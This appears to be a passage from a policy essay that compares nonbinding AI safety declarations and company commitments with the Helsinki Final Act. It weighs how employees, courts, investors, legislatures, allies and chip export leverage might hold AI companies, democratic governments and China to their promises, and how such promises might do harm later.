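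The contrast with Helsinki can be exaggerated. Free speech helped make the Soviet Communist Party lose its state, and most developers would lose less than that by pausing. But party leaders did not foresee that loss in 1975, whereas developers think about their competitors all the time.

A company can open a channel for whistleblowers, report incidents or keep its test agents off the internet without falling far behind its rivals. Keeping test agents offline also protects the company itself. A delayed effect is therefore more plausible for promises about openness and basic care than for promises to stop.

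### Governments that know the story

Brezhnev misjudged what he was signing, but governments today have the benefit of hindsight and of retrospectives such as one by the Centre for European Reform (2025). Even Kissinger came to credit the conference with speeding up the Soviet collapse, in his 1994 book *Diplomacy*. A cautious government might therefore refuse such texts or weaken them.

There is no good public evidence that any government has refused to sign an AI declaration because of Helsinki. Britain and the United States gave other reasons for not signing the Paris declaration in 2025. But a government would be unlikely to admit this motive publicly, and the negotiating records are still closed.

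The nearest parallel comes from China, where Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, has warned that AI safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technological rise, according to *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026). The fear is that an agreement could be used against China, but it concerns technology rather than dissidents.

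Company lawyers are more likely to weaken such commitments, and they have more reason to study Nike's settlement and Facebook's fine than to study the Moscow Helsinki Group.

Communist governments accepted further commitments at Madrid in 1983 and at Vienna in 1989, even after the Final Act had embarrassed them for years. At Vienna, Honecker saw the danger and still joined the consensus. A government that knows a clause could embarrass it may still accept the clause if it wants the rest of the agreement enough.

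### Three different targets

The premises fare differently depending on whose conduct the promise is supposed to change.

| | AI companies in democracies | Democratic governments | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have they signed anything specific? | Yes, at Seoul, in Paris and at the White House | Some, in Paris, but not the United States | Three companies at Seoul, but not the government |
| Who could invoke it? | Employees, customers, investors, campaigners | Legislators, voters, allies | Officials and scientists, mostly in private |
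| Can outsiders see a breach? | Yes for publication, seldom for training | Usually | Seldom |
| Who has leverage? | Courts, state prosecutors, the EU | Voters and sometimes allies | The United States over chips, and foreign customers |
| Does anyone review the record? | Auditors, if the companies appoint them | Parliaments, if they choose to | Nobody outside China |
| Could an effect come in time? | Possibly within months | After an election or a shock | Probably only if leaders already want it |

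### AI companies in democracies

Employees of AI companies are the closest equivalent to the dissidents, and they have far more protection. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI staff risked losing their shares unless they promised never to criticise the company. Within a week OpenAI said it would release former staff from these agreements.

Google's staff won a larger concession in 2018, when thousands of them protested against a Pentagon contract. The company let the contract lapse and pledged not to build AI for weapons. Employees could not stop the company from dropping that pledge in February 2025, and they may have less influence if AI takes over more of their work.

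The biggest difference from Helsinki is the role of the courts. A Soviet court sent Orlov to a labour camp, while an American court can make a company hand over internal records to the people suing it. This partly answers the objection that nobody can see training runs. Historians could not read Andropov's reports until the Soviet Union collapsed, but if the case goes ahead, Bonta's lawyers may be able to read OpenAI's test records within a year or two. A judge may keep many of them confidential, and a settlement could leave the rest unseen.

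Customers seldom know whether a company has kept a safety promise, but they sometimes reward one that appears to have principles. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to lift its limits on the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. So many people downloaded its app that it reached the top of Apple's American chart. The Pentagon, itself a customer, responded to the refusal by labelling the company a supply-chain risk. Business customers can also write a developer's promises into their contracts.

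Investors have made little use of the AI commitments so far, but a case from aviation suggests how they might. In 2021 a Delaware judge let shareholders sue Boeing's directors for failing to oversee safety, after two crashes killed 346 people. One of the complaints was that the board had no committee responsible for safety. The case settled for $237.5 million. The White House accord calls for each company to have a board committee that evaluates an auditor's reports. Directors who ignore a problem in those reports will have trouble claiming that they did not know about it.

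Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the accord lets the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. A company could ask its auditor an easy question and publicise the answer. This is a serious weakness, but it limits what the audit will find more than what a court can later demand. Companies are the most promising of the three targets because they need the public's trust and can be sued.

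### Democratic governments

A democratic government has little to fear from someone quoting a declaration unless a legislature or an ally takes it up. The News International links the September accord to voters' concerns about AI before the midterm elections, but few people choose a candidate because of the Bletchley Declaration. Elections can also remove the government that made the promise. Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025, and he had even less reason to feel bound by Biden's signature on a summit text.

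Legislatures can do more to hold governments to nonbinding commitments. Congress created the Helsinki Commission, which Kissinger opposed, and gave it a staff and a budget to monitor the Final Act and report on it regularly. No legislature seems to have set up a comparable body for an AI declaration. Such a body would be cheap, and members of the opposition would have an obvious motive to use it.

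Allies can also hold each other to a promise. In 2014 NATO's members made a nonbinding pledge to move towards spending 2 per cent of national output on defence within a decade. Only three met that level at the time. NATO published each member's figures every year, and for several years most stayed below the target. By 2025 NATO estimated that every member with armed forces would reach it.

The rise in NATO members' defense spending looks very much like a delayed effect of their spending pledge, but other pressures contributed a great deal. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and Trump repeatedly threatened not to defend members that spent too little. Governments would have raised spending after the invasion without any pledge, though perhaps not to the same level. The development aid target was also numerical and tracked by annual statistics, but aid recipients could not threaten donor governments.

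AI declarations currently resemble the aid target more than the NATO pledge. They set no numerical targets, and the ally that could withhold the most, the United States, has not signed the Paris Declaration. European governments could make access to shared computing resources or testing data depend on keeping the declaration's promises, but they would put more pressure on one another than on the United States.

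### China

In December 2008 Liu Xiaobo and about three hundred others tried to repeat Charter 77 in China. They published Charter 08, which took its name from the Czechoslovak manifesto and noted that China had signed the two UN human-rights covenants. A court sentenced Liu to eleven years in prison, and he died in custody in 2017. The Chinese authorities evidently considered such a text dangerous, and a Chinese citizen who set up a group to monitor AI promises could not expect to be safe.

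Scientists and officials can invoke the declarations more freely, provided they work inside the system. A Chinese researcher who thinks that models could escape control can remind a ministry that the government said something similar at Bletchley. But the Soviet case suggests that such arguments succeed mainly when the leader already wants to change policy.

American and Chinese leaders may not mean the same thing by AI risk. Two contributors to the collection by Lewis and colleagues disagree about how much the governments have in common. Kevin Allison expects little from talks because Beijing's overriding concern is to protect the Party. Emily Otto thinks the two governments share an interest in keeping AI under control, since either would try frantically to stop a system that was improving itself in a catastrophic direction. They may share that interest, but a government that reacts only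 at that point may be too late.

Advanced chips are the obvious candidate for linkage, since American companies design the best ones and Washington restricts their export. So far it has used them to bargain for other things. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for 25 per cent of the revenue, with no safety promise included in the deal. Chinese regulators had meanwhile discouraged companies from buying some Nvidia chips, and weaker Chinese demand would reduce what Washington could obtain in exchange.

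Thorbecke thinks linkage would be a mistake anyway, and that AI safety talks should be kept separate from the economic contest because "existential risks can't become bargaining chips". The Soviet record supports both sides of this argument. After Congress passed the Jackson–Vanik amendment, Moscow cancelled a trade agreement in January 1975, and Jewish emigration fell from about 35,000 in 1973 to 13,000 in 1975. It recovered later in the decade, when Moscow again hoped for concessions. Linkage seems to have worked better as a possible reward than as a public ultimatum.

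Foreign customers offer another form of leverage. Yang reports that on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models, Chinese models went from a small minority of traffic in February 2026 to a majority in September. Chinese developers that want European customers already have to comply with the EU's rules. This leverage is weaker for models with downloadable weights, because a user can keep running a copy whatever the developer does.

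An earlier agreement between the American and Chinese governments is a discouraging precedent. In September 2015, under threat of American sanctions, Xi agreed with President Barack Obama that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. The security company FireEye found fewer Chinese intrusions over the following months but traced the decline to mid-2014, before the agreement. By 2018 a senior American official was accusing China of going well beyond its terms. Elly Rostoum, writing with Lewis and colleagues, now calls the deal "pretty much gone".

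The new AI channel may have even less institutional support. Yang describes it as an open line between Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, with no standing technical staff. A commentary published by CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, argues for sustained contact partly because a Chinese open model helped contain the Hugging Face attack. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent expected the two sides to share methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If they do, each will know a little more about what the other considers dangerous, but governments can exchange testing methods for years without holding each other to their promises.

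### Delayed harm

A promise can also do damage years later. Csernatoni worries that symbolic gestures at summits will obscure the need for enforceable rules. Hospitals and power companies that believe AI companies have agreed to test their models may ask fewer questions before buying them. The harm would appear only when something failed, and by then the system could be difficult to remove. The same false reassurance could lead a legislature to delay a law.

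Backlash would probably be milder than it was in Moscow, where the KGB imprisoned the monitors. A company embarrassed by its own safety report can publish a vaguer one next time. It can also tell fewer employees about test results, which would make internal warnings less likely. Outsiders might then know less than if the company had promised nothing.

Some people could suffer more directly, as Orlov did. An engineer in San Francisco might read that governments in Paris promised protection from retaliation, report a concern, and then learn that the United States did not sign. California law protects some reports of catastrophic risk, but an employee in another state who relied on the Paris text, which gives no protection there, could lose their job and be sued.

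Governments can also use safety promises against their own citizens. A Chinese official who regards criticism of the Party as a risk could cite a commitment to "safe and trustworthy" AI to justify censoring a chatbot, and the wording of most AI declarations would not rule this out.
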